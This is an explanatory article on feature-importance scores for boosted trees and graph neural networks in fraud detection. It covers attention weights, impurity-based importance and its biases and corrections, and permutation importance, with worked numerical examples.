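# Feature-importance scores in graph neural networks and tree ensembles: attention weights, tree-based scores and permutation measures

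## Tree ensembles, graph neural networks and what an importance score claims

A feature is one input variable of a predictive model, such as a column of a table, and a feature-importance score is a number that ranks it against the other features by how much it matters. Analysts compute these scores because the most accurate models combine hundreds of small rules or many thousands of fitted numbers, so nobody can read the reasons for a prediction directly from the model. The several methods for computing the scores do not all measure the same thing.

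Suppose a bank's analysts train two fraud models on the same accounts and labels. The first, a set of boosted decision trees, uses only a table with one row per account, whose columns include the account's age, the number of distinct senders last month, and the share of incoming money that leaves within a day. The second, a graph attention network, uses the same columns plus the transactions that link the accounts. The analysts then chart what is important in each model. Account age ranks first in the tree chart. In the graph network's chart, which is built from attention weights, most of the weight is on transfers with a handful of counterparties, and account age doesn't appear. Investigators with the first chart go after new accounts and those with the second go after the counterparties, yet both charts may be right.

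Although the bank is invented, the pairing of models comes from published work. In *Money-Mule Detection as a Relational Learning Problem*, Ahmad and Deodhar (2026) trained graph networks and three boosted-tree models on 94,063 labelled Indian bank accounts, 2.6% of them mules (accounts that pass on criminal money). Of 373 mules in the held-out data, their graph network caught 337, while the tree models caught between 222 and 236. XGBoost, a widely used boosted-tree library, did better in the first hundred alerts, with 99 true mules to the graph network's 92. The tree models used 58 columns per account and had no information about the account's neighbours, which Ahmad and Deodhar think is the most likely reason for the graph network's overall lead. The size of that lead depends on settings. When they sampled fewer neighbours, the graph network's area under the precision-recall curve fell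 from 0.815 to 0.746, close to the best tree model's 0.73. *GADBench* (Tang, Hua and colleagues, 2023) compared 29 models on ten datasets and found that tree ensembles with simple summaries of each node's neighbours could beat graph networks designed for the task. A bank therefore has good reason to run both kinds of model, and someone will eventually compare their feature-importance charts.

### How the two models reach a prediction

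A decision tree is a chain of yes/no tests, such as whether an account is under 90 days old and, if so, whether more than 80% of its incoming money leaves within a day. Each test is a split on one feature, and every path through the tests ends in a leaf, which holds a number, here a fraud score. Training builds the tree from the top down. The algorithm sorts the accounts by a feature, scans the possible thresholds, and calculates how much each split would reduce the error (or the mixing of fraudulent and honest accounts). It keeps the best split across all the available features and repeats the search in each resulting group. XGBoost's *Introduction to Boosted Trees* explains that searching one step at a time is a compromise, because nobody can enumerate all possible trees. A feature that is narrowly passed over at one split may therefore get little use further down, if the chosen feature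 has already separated the accounts in much the same way.

Single trees are unstable, so practitioners combine many of them into a tree ensemble. In a random forest, each tree is trained on a random resample of the rows, and only a few randomly chosen features are considered at each split. The forest then averages the trees' outputs or takes their majority vote. Gradient boosting adds trees one at a time, each fitted to the errors of the earlier ones. For example, if a fraudulent account is labeled 1 and the trees so far add up to 0.6, the next tree is trained under squared error to predict the remaining 0.4. Both methods produce a combination of tree outputs, but they train the trees differently, which matters a good deal for importance scores.

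A graph consists of nodes and of edges that join them. In the bank's graph the accounts are nodes, the transfers are edges, and each node carries its row of the table as its node features. A graph neural network updates each node's list of numbers (its representation) from those of its neighbours. One round of this is called message passing, and *Graph Learning Should Move Beyond Restrictive Views of Spectral and Message-Passing GNNs* (2026) gives the general form, here in simplified notation:

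h′(u) = UPDATE( h(u), AGGREGATE{ h(v) : v is a neighbour of u } )

Here h(u) is the current representation of node u and h′(u) is the new one. The aggregation must give the same result whatever order the neighbours come in, so a sum or an average works.

In a simplified example, each account holds one number. Account A has the value 2, and its three neighbours have 10, 4 and 1. The aggregation step averages the neighbours' values to get 5. If the update step takes the midpoint between a node's old value and the neighbour average, A's new value is 3.5. Every account updates at the same time. In the second round, the values A receives already reflect its neighbours' own neighbours, so A's value now depends on accounts two transfers away. A real network also multiplies by learned matrices and applies non-linear functions, but information flows in the same way.

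A graph attention network (GAT) replaces the plain average with a weighted one, computing each weight from the representations of the two nodes it connects. If A's weights on its neighbours are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the aggregate is 7.9 instead of 5, and A's new value is 4.95. These weights, which sum to one, are the attention weights in the bank's second chart. *Geometric Deep Learning* (2021) describes the design as more flexible than networks with fixed edge weights and less computationally demanding than networks that compute a whole vector for each edge. *Graph-Transformer Fraud Detection with Self-Supervised Pretraining and Conformal Risk Control* (2026) describes a fraud model much like the bank's, with accounts as nodes, transfers as edges and a two-layer GAT.

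### Three questions behind the word "importance"

If account age ranks highest, that could mean that the fitted model relies on age, that age carries information about fraud regardless of the model used, or that changing the age of accounts would change the amount of fraud. The first claim is about the model, the second about the data and the third about the world, and one can be true of a feature when another is false.

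Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, define such meanings of importance by asking when a feature has *no* importance. A feature has no importance for the model if the prediction function f can be written without it, so that f(x) = g(all the other features) for every possible input x. This condition does not depend on the data.

People often confuse two conditions on the data. A feature may be statistically independent of the outcome when taken alone, or independent of it once the other features are known. Neither implies the other. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) gives a coin-flip example that also applies to the bank. Suppose two warning flags are each on for half the accounts, independently of each other, and fraud occurs exactly when one flag is on and the other is off. Half the accounts are fraudulent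 whether a given flag is on or off, so one flag alone doesn't help predict fraud, but both together predict it perfectly. Near-copies of a column show the opposite pattern, since each is informative alone but one of them adds nothing once the other is known.

A feature has no importance in the world if changing its value by intervention leaves the outcome's distribution unchanged. For example, if a bank made every new customer wait three months before the first transfer, fraud might not fall, because fraudsters might wait too. This could happen even though new accounts may well be riskier and the trees may well split on account age.

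*Inherent Inconsistencies of Feature Importance* (2022) argues that analysts often use importance as a stand-in for causal analysis without admitting it. In its example, people chew gum either because they smoke or because their ears hurt. Earache by itself is unrelated to cancer, so a model with only an earache column gives it no importance. If the model also has a column for gum but none for smoking, earache helps to predict cancer, because a gum-chewer without earache is probably a smoker. The importance score for earache then rises, even though curing earaches would prevent no cancers.

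The questions sometimes have the same answer. If the bank assigned a daily transfer cap by lottery, any association between the cap and later fraud would reflect an effect of the cap, because nothing else decided who got it. Raskutti and colleagues prove a result of this kind for randomised features. They also prove that the model uses a feature if and only if the feature adds information beyond the others, given some regularity conditions and two requirements that few bank tables meet: the function f must determine the outcome exactly, and no feature can be redundant.

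Two experiments in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) show how much the choice of question matters in practice. They compared two versions of Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the features. One version breaks the correlations between features and the other respects them. The first experiment trained a model of loan default, ranked each applicant's features, and set the top-ranked features to their average values, one at a time. Predicted risk fell much faster with the ranking that breaks correlations. The second experiment simulated a drug response from 40 genes out of 1,000 and fitted a sparse linear model. There, the ranking that respects correlations recovered more of the 40 genes. Chen and colleagues conclude that neither version is better in general. However, each test favored the version that did better on it. The loan test measured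 the model's own output, which favors a score that follows the model's inputs. A lower predicted risk also doesn't show that the applicant would be more likely to repay.

Two importance measures can rank the features of a single model differently. Ewald and colleagues fitted one random forest to 731 days of bicycle rentals and ranked its features by permutation importance (the rise in error when a column is shuffled) and by refitting importance (the rise in error when the model is retrained without the column). The two rankings shared several top features but ordered them differently. Rankings can also vary with the model. *Nonparametric Feature Impact and Importance* (2020) reports meaningfully different rankings when the same Shapley-based method was applied to four models of the same housing data.

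### Faithfulness

Faithfulness is how closely a score reflects what the fitted model uses to make its predictions. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, contrast it with plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. An investigator may find a chart that ranks account age first plausible because new accounts have always caused problems, but the model may not rely on age. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, since people who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. They worry about a judge who reads a prediction of reoffending accompanied by a convincing but unfaithful explanation.

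They also argue that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree. Any short explanation of a complicated model leaves something out, so a determined critic can always find an input where it misleads. It is more useful to know how faithful a score is for a particular model and particular inputs.

For graph networks, *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) defines the degree of faithfulness, a graded measure that is the harmonic mean of an explanation's sufficiency and necessity. For example, the explanation for a flagged account might be a set of five transfers. The set is sufficient if the prediction holds when everything else is disturbed, and necessary if the prediction changes when the five transfers are disturbed. An explanation that fails completely on either part scores zero.

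A score can be unfaithful to the model and still be useful. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model of five-year mortality on survey data from 25,535 people, using age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference but not body mass index. Shapley values that account for correlations still gave body mass index some of the credit, because it is correlated with features the model did use. That credit is false as a description of the model, but it hints that the model may be relying on a stand-in for an excluded variable. Such a hint might be useful to a bank that must keep a protected attribute out of its decisions.

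### One prediction or the whole model, and features, nodes or edges

A local score measures how much a column matters to one prediction, such as the decision to flag a particular account, while a global score measures how much it matters to the model's behaviour over all accounts. The small tree above uses the pass-through share only for accounts under 90 days old. Changing that column would not alter the prediction for a ten-year-old account, so its local importance there is zero, even though the model uses it for newer accounts. However, a column that the model never uses has no influence on any prediction.

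Analysts often build a global ranking by averaging the sizes of local scores, so the ranking depends on the sample. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) does this for an XGBoost model with 79 features, across 2,000 test transactions. The number of distinct senders to the receiving account ranked ninth. The sending account's number of connections scored zero, probably because most sending accounts appeared only once in the data, so the column hardly varied. That zero is not evidence that a sender's connections never matter in fraud.

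Scores in a table model belong to columns, but scores in a graph network can belong to nodes (this counterparty mattered), edges (this transfer mattered) or features. Feature scores in a graph network are also ambiguous in a way that tree scores are not, because account age enters the calculation both as the flagged account's own age and as the ages of its neighbours. In *Explainable Fraud Detection with GNNExplainer and Shapley Values*, Dao (2025) applied GNNExplainer to simulated payments. For a single prediction, this method produces one set of weights for edges and a separate set for features. The weights are never negative, so they do not show whether an edge pushed the fraud score up or down. *Detecting Fraud in Financial Networks* (2025) presents its explanation of a transaction as a list of the ten top edges. Shuffling columns cannot produce such a list, and this difference in units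 is one reason the bank's two charts are hard to compare.

### When a model ignores a good predictor

Differences in units would not settle the matter even if they went away. Suppose the bank's table holds the number of distinct senders twice, because two departments each supplied it under their own name. Call the columns x₁ and x₂. They are always equal, and let the outcome to predict, y, be a risk rating that equals them both. This is in essence a pair of examples from Raskutti and colleagues. Three models all predict y perfectly:

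| Model | Prediction when x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 2 | Prediction when x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 0 | Uses x₁? | Uses x₂? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f = x₂ | 2 | 0 | No | Yes |
| f = x₁ | 2 | 2 | Yes | No |
| f = ½x₁ + ½x₂ | 2 | 1 | Yes | Yes |

The models give identical outputs on real accounts and differ only at inputs such as (2, 0), which never occur. The first model ignores x₁, so a faithful score for x₁ is zero, although x₁ alone would predict the rating without error. The facts about the data are the same in all three rows. Each column is fully informative alone and adds nothing to the other. The table doesn't show whether actually changing the number of senders would change anything.

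The training method determines which of the three a bank ends up with. According to *Inherent Inconsistencies of Feature Importance*, lasso regression, which favours few non-zero coefficients, puts all the importance on one of two equivalent features, while ridge regression, which favours small coefficients, divides it equally. Random forests and boosting differ in a similar way. According to XGBoost's documentation, each tree in a random forest picks between two perfectly correlated features at random, so each feature gets roughly half the credit and looks less informative than it is. In boosting, once a tree has used one of the features, the other has little error left to reduce, so the credit tends to concentrate on one of them. The documentation also cautions that actual results are not always this clear-cut.

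Real columns are seldom exact copies, but the bank's two models come close to this situation. The number of distinct senders is a column in the table, and the senders themselves are neighbours in the graph, so a suspicious pattern among them can appear in both. If the trees detect the pattern from the columns and the graph network detects it from the neighbours, the charts will differ even if each accurately describes its own model.

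## Impurity-based importance in random forests and boosted trees

Each split in a tree reduces the error on the training rows. The simplest importance score for a feature is the sum of the reductions from its splits, called impurity importance or mean decrease in impurity (MDI). MDI takes almost no extra computation because the training algorithm has already calculated every term. Zhou and Hooker (2020), in *Unbiased Measurement of Feature Importance in Tree-Based Methods*, noted that MDI was the default score for almost every tree-based model in the Python library scikit-learn, and the only built-in one for random forests. The bank's tree chart comes from a boosted model and probably shows a score closely related to MDI.

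### Computing MDI by hand

Impurity is a measure of how mixed the outcomes in a node are. For a fraud label coded 0 or 1, the variance serves well. It equals p(1 − p), where p is the fraudulent share of the node's accounts. (The Gini index, which classification software usually reports, is exactly twice as large and gives the same ranking.) If a split sends the n(t) rows of node t into a left group L and a right group R, the impurity decrease is

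Δ(t) = I(t) − [n(L)/n(t)] · I(L) − [n(R)/n(t)] · I(R)

and the importance of feature j in one tree is

MDI(j) = sum of [n(t)/n] · Δ(t) over all nodes t that split on j

where n is the number of rows in the whole tree. A forest's MDI is the average of this over its trees.

For example, a tree grown on 20 accounts, 8 of them fraudulent, has an impurity of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 at the top. The first split separates accounts under 90 days old from the rest, giving 10 young accounts with 7 frauds (impurity 0.21) and 10 older accounts with 1 fraud (impurity 0.09). The split reduces impurity by 0.24 − ½ × 0.21 − ½ × 0.09 = 0.09.

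Among the young accounts, a split on the pass-through share puts the 7 frauds in one leaf and the 3 honest accounts in another. Both leaves are pure, so impurity falls by the full 0.21, which counts for 0.105 because the split applies to only half the accounts. Among the older accounts, a second split on age separates 2 accounts, one of them fraudulent (impurity 0.25), from 8 honest ones. This lowers impurity by 0.09 − 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.04, which counts for 0.02 after the same weighting.

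Account age therefore has an MDI of 0.09 + 0.02 = 0.11, and the pass-through share has 0.105. Together they account for 0.215 of the root's impurity of 0.24, and the other 0.025 remains in the one mixed leaf. The scores and the remaining impurity always add up to the root's impurity, because each intermediate node's impurity is added once as a parent and subtracted once as a child. Most of the problems with MDI arise because, if the tree keeps splitting until every leaf is pure, the scores must add up to the entire variance of the outcome, including any part that nobody could have predicted.

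### Gain, cover and split count

Boosting libraries offer several scores under the one heading of feature importance. Stack Abuse's *Get Feature Importance from XGBRegressor with XGBoost* lists XGBoost's options. "Weight" is the number of splits that use a feature, "gain" is the average reduction in training loss per split, and "cover" is the average amount of data that those splits handle. Totals are available for the last two. For the 20-account tree, treated as a single boosted tree with squared error and no regularisation, the scores are:

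| Score | Account age | Pass-through share |
|---|---|---|
| Split count ("weight") | 2 | 1 |
| Total gain, per account | 0.11 | 0.105 |
| Average gain per split, per account | 0.055 | 0.105 |
| Average cover | 15 accounts | 10 accounts |

Account age ranks first on three of the scores but falls well behind on average gain, because the small gain from its second split lowers the average. In a real boosted model, the gains in later trees measure how much of the error left by earlier trees a feature removes.

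The score an analyst gets depends on which function they call. According to MLJAR's *Xgboost Feature Importance Computed in 3 Ways with Python*, XGBoost's scikit-learn-style interface defaults to gain, whereas the get_score method of the underlying model object defaults to weight. The library's plotting function also defaults to weight, according to a copy of its code documentation in Medial EarlySign's *Medial Code Documentation*. It labels this count of splits "F score", which an analyst could easily mistake for a measure of accuracy. LightGBM, another boosting library, also defaults to the split count, but its "gain" option returns the total over all splits, whereas XGBoost's returns the average. On the small tree above, the two libraries' "gain" scores would therefore rank different features first.

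Split counts are the crudest of these scores because a split that separates two accounts near the bottom of a tree counts as much as the split at the top. Whichever score the bank picks, it should label its chart with the names of the score and the library.

### Useless features with positive scores

A split can't increase the variance within the training rows, so no term in the MDI sum is negative. A column of random numbers therefore gets a positive score if any tree splits on it, and trees split on some random columns more often than others. With 1,000 rows, a continuous column has 999 possible thresholds, while a yes/no column has only one. The best of 999 random splits will usually look better than a single random split. Leo Breiman and his co-authors noted this preference for columns with more possible splits in their 1984 book on decision trees, and Carolin Strobl and colleagues demonstrated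 it thoroughly for random forests in 2007.

Zhou and Hooker ran a similar simulation. They generated 1,000 rows with one continuous column and four categorical columns with 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories, and drew the outcome independently of all five. Over 100 repetitions, with forests of 100 trees at most five levels deep, all five columns got positive scores. Categorical columns with more categories scored higher. The continuous column most often ranked first when the outcome was a number, but the 20-category column scored higher than it did when the outcome was yes or no.

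They then gave the binary column some real influence and checked how much it needed to rank first. With a yes/no outcome, its correlation with the outcome had to exceed 0.2. With a numerical outcome and noise of variance 1, its coefficient had to exceed 0.6, so a column explaining about 8% of the variance could still rank below pure noise.

The search for the best threshold is only one cause of the bias towards columns with more values. Louppe (2014), in *Understanding Random Forests*, reran the 2007 design with 120 rows and 500 trees, and included trees that choose their split features at random and make one branch for every value. These trees showed the same bias. When a node holds few rows, dividing them into many small groups makes the outcomes look better separated than they are. Louppe shows that this overstatement grows with the number of values and shrinks with the number of rows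 in the node.

The effect is easy to find in real data. Zhou and Hooker added a column of random numbers to 5,000 rows of US census data, where the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. MDI ranked the random column third out of 14. A sampling weight that has little to do with income was also in the top three. In the Boston housing data, where nearly all the columns are continuous, the random column still outranked a few real ones but distorted the ranking much less. The bank's table is closer to the census data because it mixes account age in days with yes/no flags, such as whether the customer has passed an identity check.

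### Depth and leaf size

How much credit can useless features collect in total? Li, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *A Debiased MDI Feature Importance Measure for Random Forests*, proved an upper bound on the expected amount:

expected MDI of all useless features together ≤ C · d · log(np) / m

Here d is the depth of the deepest tree, m is the smallest number of rows allowed in a leaf, n is the number of rows, p is the number of features, and C is a constant. The d · log(np) term arises because a tree of depth d can produce at most (np)^d distinct groups of rows, and each group is another chance to mistake noise for signal. The m is in the denominator because averages over larger groups fluctuate less. If every feature is categorical with a limited number of categories, log(np) falls to log(p), which is consistent with the simulations.

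Nobody knows C for a given table, so the bound shows how the problem scales but can't be used to correct a score. It also assumes that the useless features are independent of each other and of the useful ones, which is seldom true of bank data. The bound still gives practical guidance on leaf size, since it depends directly on leaf size but only logarithmically on the number of features. Li and colleagues expect the credit given to useless features to be very small once leaves hold more than about √n rows, or 100 rows in a table of 10,000. In a balanced tree, this means counting only the splits in the upper half. Useful features also lose some credit, but much more slowly in their simulations.

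In Zhou and Hooker's hardest test, MDI ranked features less accurately when the trees were deeper. The simulated data had 1,000 rows and ten features. Only one feature, which was binary, affected the outcome, and its effect was weak. With trees three levels deep, MDI ranked this feature about fourth on average. At ten levels, the feature ranked last in all 100 repetitions. Random forests usually grow deep trees because these predict well, so the depth that suits prediction is close to the worst for MDI.

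### Why a continuous feature absorbs the noise

Li and colleagues' bound limits how much undeserved importance features can receive but doesn't identify which features receive it. Li and Melikechi (2026) address this question in *Just Add Noise* for tables that mix continuous and categorical columns. In their first case, no feature is related to the outcome, and the probability that the first split falls on a continuous feature approaches one as the number of rows grows. This happens because a continuous feature gains a new threshold with every row, while the number of ways to split a categorical feature stays fixed (at most seven for four categories). If the trees have limited depth and every node that splits holds at least a fixed fraction of the data, the continuous features end up with all the importance.

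Their result for features that do matter is more surprising. Let the outcome be

Y = X + Z + noise

where X is a standard normal variable, Z is −1 or +1 with equal probability, and the noise is also standard normal. All three are independent and each has variance 1, so X and Z contribute equally. In fully grown trees, however, X's share of the MDI tends to 2/3 and Z's to 1/3.

The total variance is 3, and splitting on Z removes 1. The best single split on X, at zero, removes only 2/π, or about 0.64, so with enough rows every tree splits on Z first. After that split, Z has the same value in every row of each branch and can't be split again, so its score stays at 1.

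A variance of 2 remains, of which 1 comes from X and 1 is noise. The tree keeps splitting until its leaves are pure, and X is the only column that still varies. Suppose two rows have the same Z, X values of 0.50 and 0.51, and outcomes of 1.9 and −0.2. Almost all of the difference in outcome is noise, but the tree still splits between them at X = 0.505, and the formula adds the resulting drop in training variance to X's score. After enough such splits, X's score includes both its own variance of 1 and the noise variance of 1, so the final scores are 2 for X and 1 for Z.

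In Li and Melikechi's general result, Z's share of the importance is its own variance divided by the variance of Y, and X gets the rest. If the noise had a variance of 4 instead of 1, X's share would be 5/6. With no noise, X and Z would have equal shares. The distortion is therefore worst where outcomes are hardest to predict, and fraud labels are surely noisy because they depend on who got caught. The proof covers trees that consider every feature at each split and train on all the rows, so it does not strictly apply to a standard random forest, for which the evidence comes from simulations.

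### Three ways to correct the bias

Zhou and Hooker compare the problem to grading a model on its own training data, and they correct it with out-of-bag data, the third or so of the rows that each tree in a random forest leaves out. Their corrected score, unbiased feature importance (UFI), replaces each squared class share in the Gini index with the product of that class's training and out-of-bag shares. Suppose a useless split divides a half-fraudulent node into two equal groups that are 80% and 20% fraudulent in training. The ordinary Gini index falls from 0.5 to 1 − 0.8² − 0.2² = 0.32, a gain of 0.18. In the out-of-bag rows both groups are still about half fraudulent, so the corrected index of the first group is 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.5. The second group's index is also 0.5, so the gain disappears.

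For numerical outcomes, the out-of-bag decrease alone would overcorrect and give negative scores, so UFI adds the training decrease to it. Zhou and Hooker prove that the expected score is zero for a feature that has no relation to the outcome in any region of the data. In the test that MDI failed, UFI gave the informative feature an average rank between 1.4 and 1.7 at both depths. In the census data, the random column's score fell to about zero.

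Li and colleagues also use out-of-bag rows. They show that a feature's MDI equals the covariance, over the training rows, between the outcome and the feature's contribution to the tree's predictions, and they calculate the same covariance on out-of-bag rows instead. Zhou and Hooker object that this only reduces the bias and has no guarantee like the one for their own method.

Trees in a conditional inference forest choose the feature before the threshold. A standard tree picks both in one search, which favors features with many possible thresholds. A conditional inference tree first tests each feature for association with the outcome, typically by comparing the observed association with those found after randomly shuffling the labels. It then picks the feature with the strongest evidence of association and searches for a threshold on that feature. If no feature passes the test, the node becomes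 a leaf. This should also prevent much of the noise absorption described above, because features will usually fail the test at a node where only noise remains.

Milletich, Downes and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Inference Trees and Forests for Feature Selection*, judged conditional inference forests by how well other models predicted when given only the forests' top-ranked features. Their version ranked fourth of 17 methods on 22 classification datasets and third of 18 on 8 regression datasets. The forests are slow to train, but stopping the tests early and searching fewer thresholds each made training several times faster and changed the prediction scores by at most 0.011.

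Li and Melikechi's remedy is the simplest. They code each category as an integer and add a random number between −0.0001 and 0.0001 to every entry. A yes/no column then contains values such as 0.00004 and 0.99997. The two groups remain clearly separated, but the column now has as many thresholds as a continuous one. In the example with X and Z, both shares converge to 1/2. Fully grown trees still credit features for fitting noise, but Z now gets half of that credit, so the ranking is fair even though the raw scores remain inflated. Across 51 benchmark datasets, the added noise left prediction error essentially unchanged.

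They compared the remedies on simulated tables of 200 rows with 25 continuous and 25 binary features. Five of each kind influenced the outcome, and the noise was as strong as the signal. Each score below is an AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen influential feature ranks above a randomly chosen uninfluential one, averaged over 100 trials. A random ranking would score 0.5.

| Method | Independent features, linear | Independent, nonlinear | Correlated features, linear | Correlated, nonlinear |
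|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, ordinary MDI | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Random forest, noise added once | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Random forest, fresh noise for each tree | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| UFI | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Conditional inference forest | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| XGBoost | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| XGBoost, noise added once | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.75 |

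The ordinary forest's score of 0.80 is only 0.05 above what a ranking would score if it put all 25 continuous features first and made no other mistake. The forest often ranked every continuous feature, including the 20 that had no effect, above every binary one.

XGBoost's rankings barely changed, and every difference was within one standard deviation. Li and Melikechi don't test why. They used each library's default settings, which limit XGBoost's trees to six levels and so leave less room for fitting noise. If they also used its default score, the average gain, many small cuts on a continuous column would lower that column's score, whereas they would raise its MDI. Adding noise did help XGBoost in a second experiment, which selected features while trying to limit the share of false ones. Plain XGBoost tended to exceed the limit, but the version with added noise stayed within it.

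Li and Melikechi tested the same selection procedure on a standard credit-risk dataset with 1,000 rows, 3 continuous columns and 17 categorical ones. They added a shuffled copy of each column, which can't predict anything except by luck. With ordinary forest scores, the procedure selected 6.7 of the 20 shuffled copies on average, including all three continuous ones in all ten runs. When they added noise to the categorical columns, it selected none of the shuffled copies.

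The work was prompted by data on 306 bladder cancer patients with 425 features, nearly all of them continuous molecular measurements. The ordinary forest gave cancer stage a median rank of 36 for predicting survival. The median rank was 1 with added noise, 2.5 with UFI and 40.5 with the conditional inference forest. Doctors have long known that stage predicts survival, so a rank of 36 looks wrong, though nothing proves that stage should rank first.

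The remedies differ more in running time than in accuracy. In Li and Melikechi's test on 1,000 rows and 50 features, an ordinary forest took 1.2 seconds, the forest with added noise took 1.9, UFI took 7.0 and the conditional inference forest took 363. For a bank with tens of thousands of accounts, adding noise is the easiest correction to try, but UFI is the better choice if the analysts need useless features to score about zero.

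### When one feature masks another

None of these corrections deals with correlated features. Suppose the bank's table includes the number of distinct senders and the number of incoming transfers, which tend to rise and fall together. At the top of a tree, a split on senders would reduce impurity by 0.080 and one on transfers by 0.078. The algorithm chooses senders, and the transfer count may then never appear in the tree, an effect called masking. A slightly different sample of accounts could reverse the order, and the chart would then show transfers and omit senders.

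Random forests weaken masking, in which a feature is rarely chosen because another gives slightly better splits. Each node considers only a random subset of features, so the second-best feature is sometimes chosen when the better one isn't among the candidates. Masking gets stronger as the number of features compared at each split increases. Louppe points out that analysts usually tune this number for accuracy, and that the value that gives the best predictions can make importance scores too high or too low. A relevant feature can even get a score of zero.

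Copies of a feature share its credit, which can distort the MDI ranking. Louppe derived the effect on MDI of adding one exact copy of a feature, for trees that choose their split features at random and have unlimited data. If the original table has p features, the credit that the copied feature earns after k others have split the data falls to (p − k)/(p + 1) of its former value. In a table of ten features, the credit earned at the top of the tree falls only to 10/11, but the credit earned after all nine others falls to 1/11, because the tree has nearly always split on the copy by then. In a digit-recognition example, the most important of seven features became the least important after Louppe added five copies of it.

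Copying one feature can also raise the score of another. In the earlier example, two warning flags predict fraud perfectly together and not at all alone. Whichever flag splits the data first gets no credit and the other gets all of it, so in random order each gets half on average. If we add a copy of flag A, flag B gets the credit whenever A or its copy comes before it, which happens in two thirds of the possible orders. B's share rises from 1/2 to 2/3 even though B itself hasn't changed, and A and its copy get 1/6 each. Louppe describes this part of the work as exploratory, and real forests choose their splits less randomly, but the effect is a good reason to look for near-duplicate columns before interpreting a low score.

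In Li and Melikechi's correlated tables, masking and the bias towards continuous features act together. They paired each binary feature with a continuous one that had a correlation of about 0.71 with it and could stand in for it in the trees. The ordinary forest's AUC in the linear case dropped from 0.80 to 0.71, and adding noise raised it only to 0.86, compared with 0.94 for independent features. The test counts a stand-in as having no influence, even though it carries information about the outcome. Recalculating importance on out-of-bag rows can't restore a masked feature, because it only rescores the splits already in the trees. Analysts who distrust MDI usually turn to permutation importance or Shapley values, but permutation importance is also zero for a feature that no tree splits on.

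## Permutation importance: the procedure and what it estimates

Permutation importance is measured on the finished model, whereas MDI is a by-product of training. An analyst shuffles one column, runs the rows through the model again and records how much the error rises. A column of random numbers can have a large MDI, but its permutation importance on new rows is about zero, because the shuffled numbers predict no worse than the original ones.

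### From out-of-bag rows to any model

Breiman, in *Random Forests* (2001), proposed the method for classification forests. For a single feature, such as account age, it works as follows:

1. Grow a tree and take its out-of-bag rows.
2. Shuffle account age among those rows, leaving the labels and all other columns in place.
3. Run the altered rows down the tree and record its vote on each.
4. After the last tree, take the majority vote on each row among the trees that didn't train on it, and calculate the share of rows misclassified.
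5. Report the percentage increase over the out-of-bag error without shuffling.

In one of Breiman's examples, a forest predicted the party of 435 members of Congress from their votes on 16 issues. Shuffling the votes on one issue tripled the error. A forest trained on that issue alone had an error of 4.3%, about the same as with all 16.

Nothing in the procedure requires trees. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, shuffle the inputs to the whole model, so their version works for anything that makes predictions. The score for feature j is

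PI(j) = average of L(y, f(x with feature j shuffled)) − average of L(y, f(x))

where f is the fitted model, L is the loss, and both averages run over the same rows, preferably held-out ones. The model is never retrained. Fisher and colleagues mainly use the ratio of the two averages, so that a score of 1 means no reliance on the feature and a score of 2 means that shuffling doubles the loss.

### What the score estimates in a linear model

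Suppose the model is linear, with coefficient b on feature x, and let e be its error on some row. Shuffling replaces x with a value x′ from another row, and the error becomes e + b(x − x′). The squared error therefore rises by

2 · e · b(x − x′) + b²(x − x′)²

If the model is the true function, e is pure noise and the first term averages zero. In the second term, x and x′ are independent draws from the same column, so their squared difference averages twice the column's variance. This gives

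PI = 2 · b² · Var(x)

Gregorutti, Michel and Saint-Pierre (2013), in *Correlation and variable importance in random forests*, prove this formula and extend it to any model that sums a separate function of each feature. In these models, the score is twice the variance of the feature's own contribution. When the features are independent, the score also equals twice the explained variance that would be lost without the feature, but this second equality no longer holds when features are correlated.

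If y = 3x₁ + x₂ + noise and both features have variance 1, the permutation scores are 2 × 9 = 18 for x₁ and 2 × 1 = 2 for x₂. A one-unit change in x₁ changes y three times as much as a one-unit change in x₂, but the score for x₁ is nine times as large. Halving each score and taking the square root recovers the coefficients, 3 and 1.

In the earlier example Y = X + Z + noise, X and Z each have a permutation importance of 2 under the true function, whereas their MDI shares tend to 2/3 and 1/3. The noise adds the same amount to the error before and after the shuffle, so it does not affect the permutation scores.

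Random-forest packages don't all compute the same quantity. Bénard, Da Veiga and Scornet (2021), in *MDA for random forests*, worked out what three common versions converge to as the data grow. With independent features, their results give these scores for the example with coefficients 3 and 1:

| Version | Software | Score for x₁ | Score for x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error of the whole forest on held-out rows | scikit-learn, randomForestSRC | 18 | 2 |
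| Error of each tree on its out-of-bag rows, then averaged | ranger, randomForestSRC | 18 | 2 |
| Error of the whole forest on out-of-bag rows | randomForestSRC | 9 | 1 |

The last version gives half the score because each tree gets its own shuffle. Averaging the trees' predictions for a row averages over many replacement values, which amounts to replacing x with the column's mean. The average squared distance from the mean is the variance, which is half the average squared difference between two values drawn independently from the column. The R package randomForest uses the tree-by-tree version but divides the result by its standard deviation. Bénard and colleagues object that this standard deviation is close to zero for a useless feature, which could give the feature a high score.

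### Training rows, held-out rows and poor models

A fitted coefficient b usually differs from the true coefficient β. With independent features, the part of a held-out row's error that involves x is (β − b)x before the shuffle and βx − bx′ after it. Squaring, averaging and subtracting gives

PI on held-out rows = 2 · b · β · Var(x)

Least squares makes the errors on the training rows uncorrelated with every feature. Hooker and Mentch (2019) show in *Please Stop Permuting Features* that a feature's average score over all shuffles of those rows is then 2b² times its variance, where b is its coefficient. A useless feature with variance 1 that picks up a coefficient of 0.2 by fitting noise would therefore score 0.08 on the training rows, but its expected score on held-out rows is zero.

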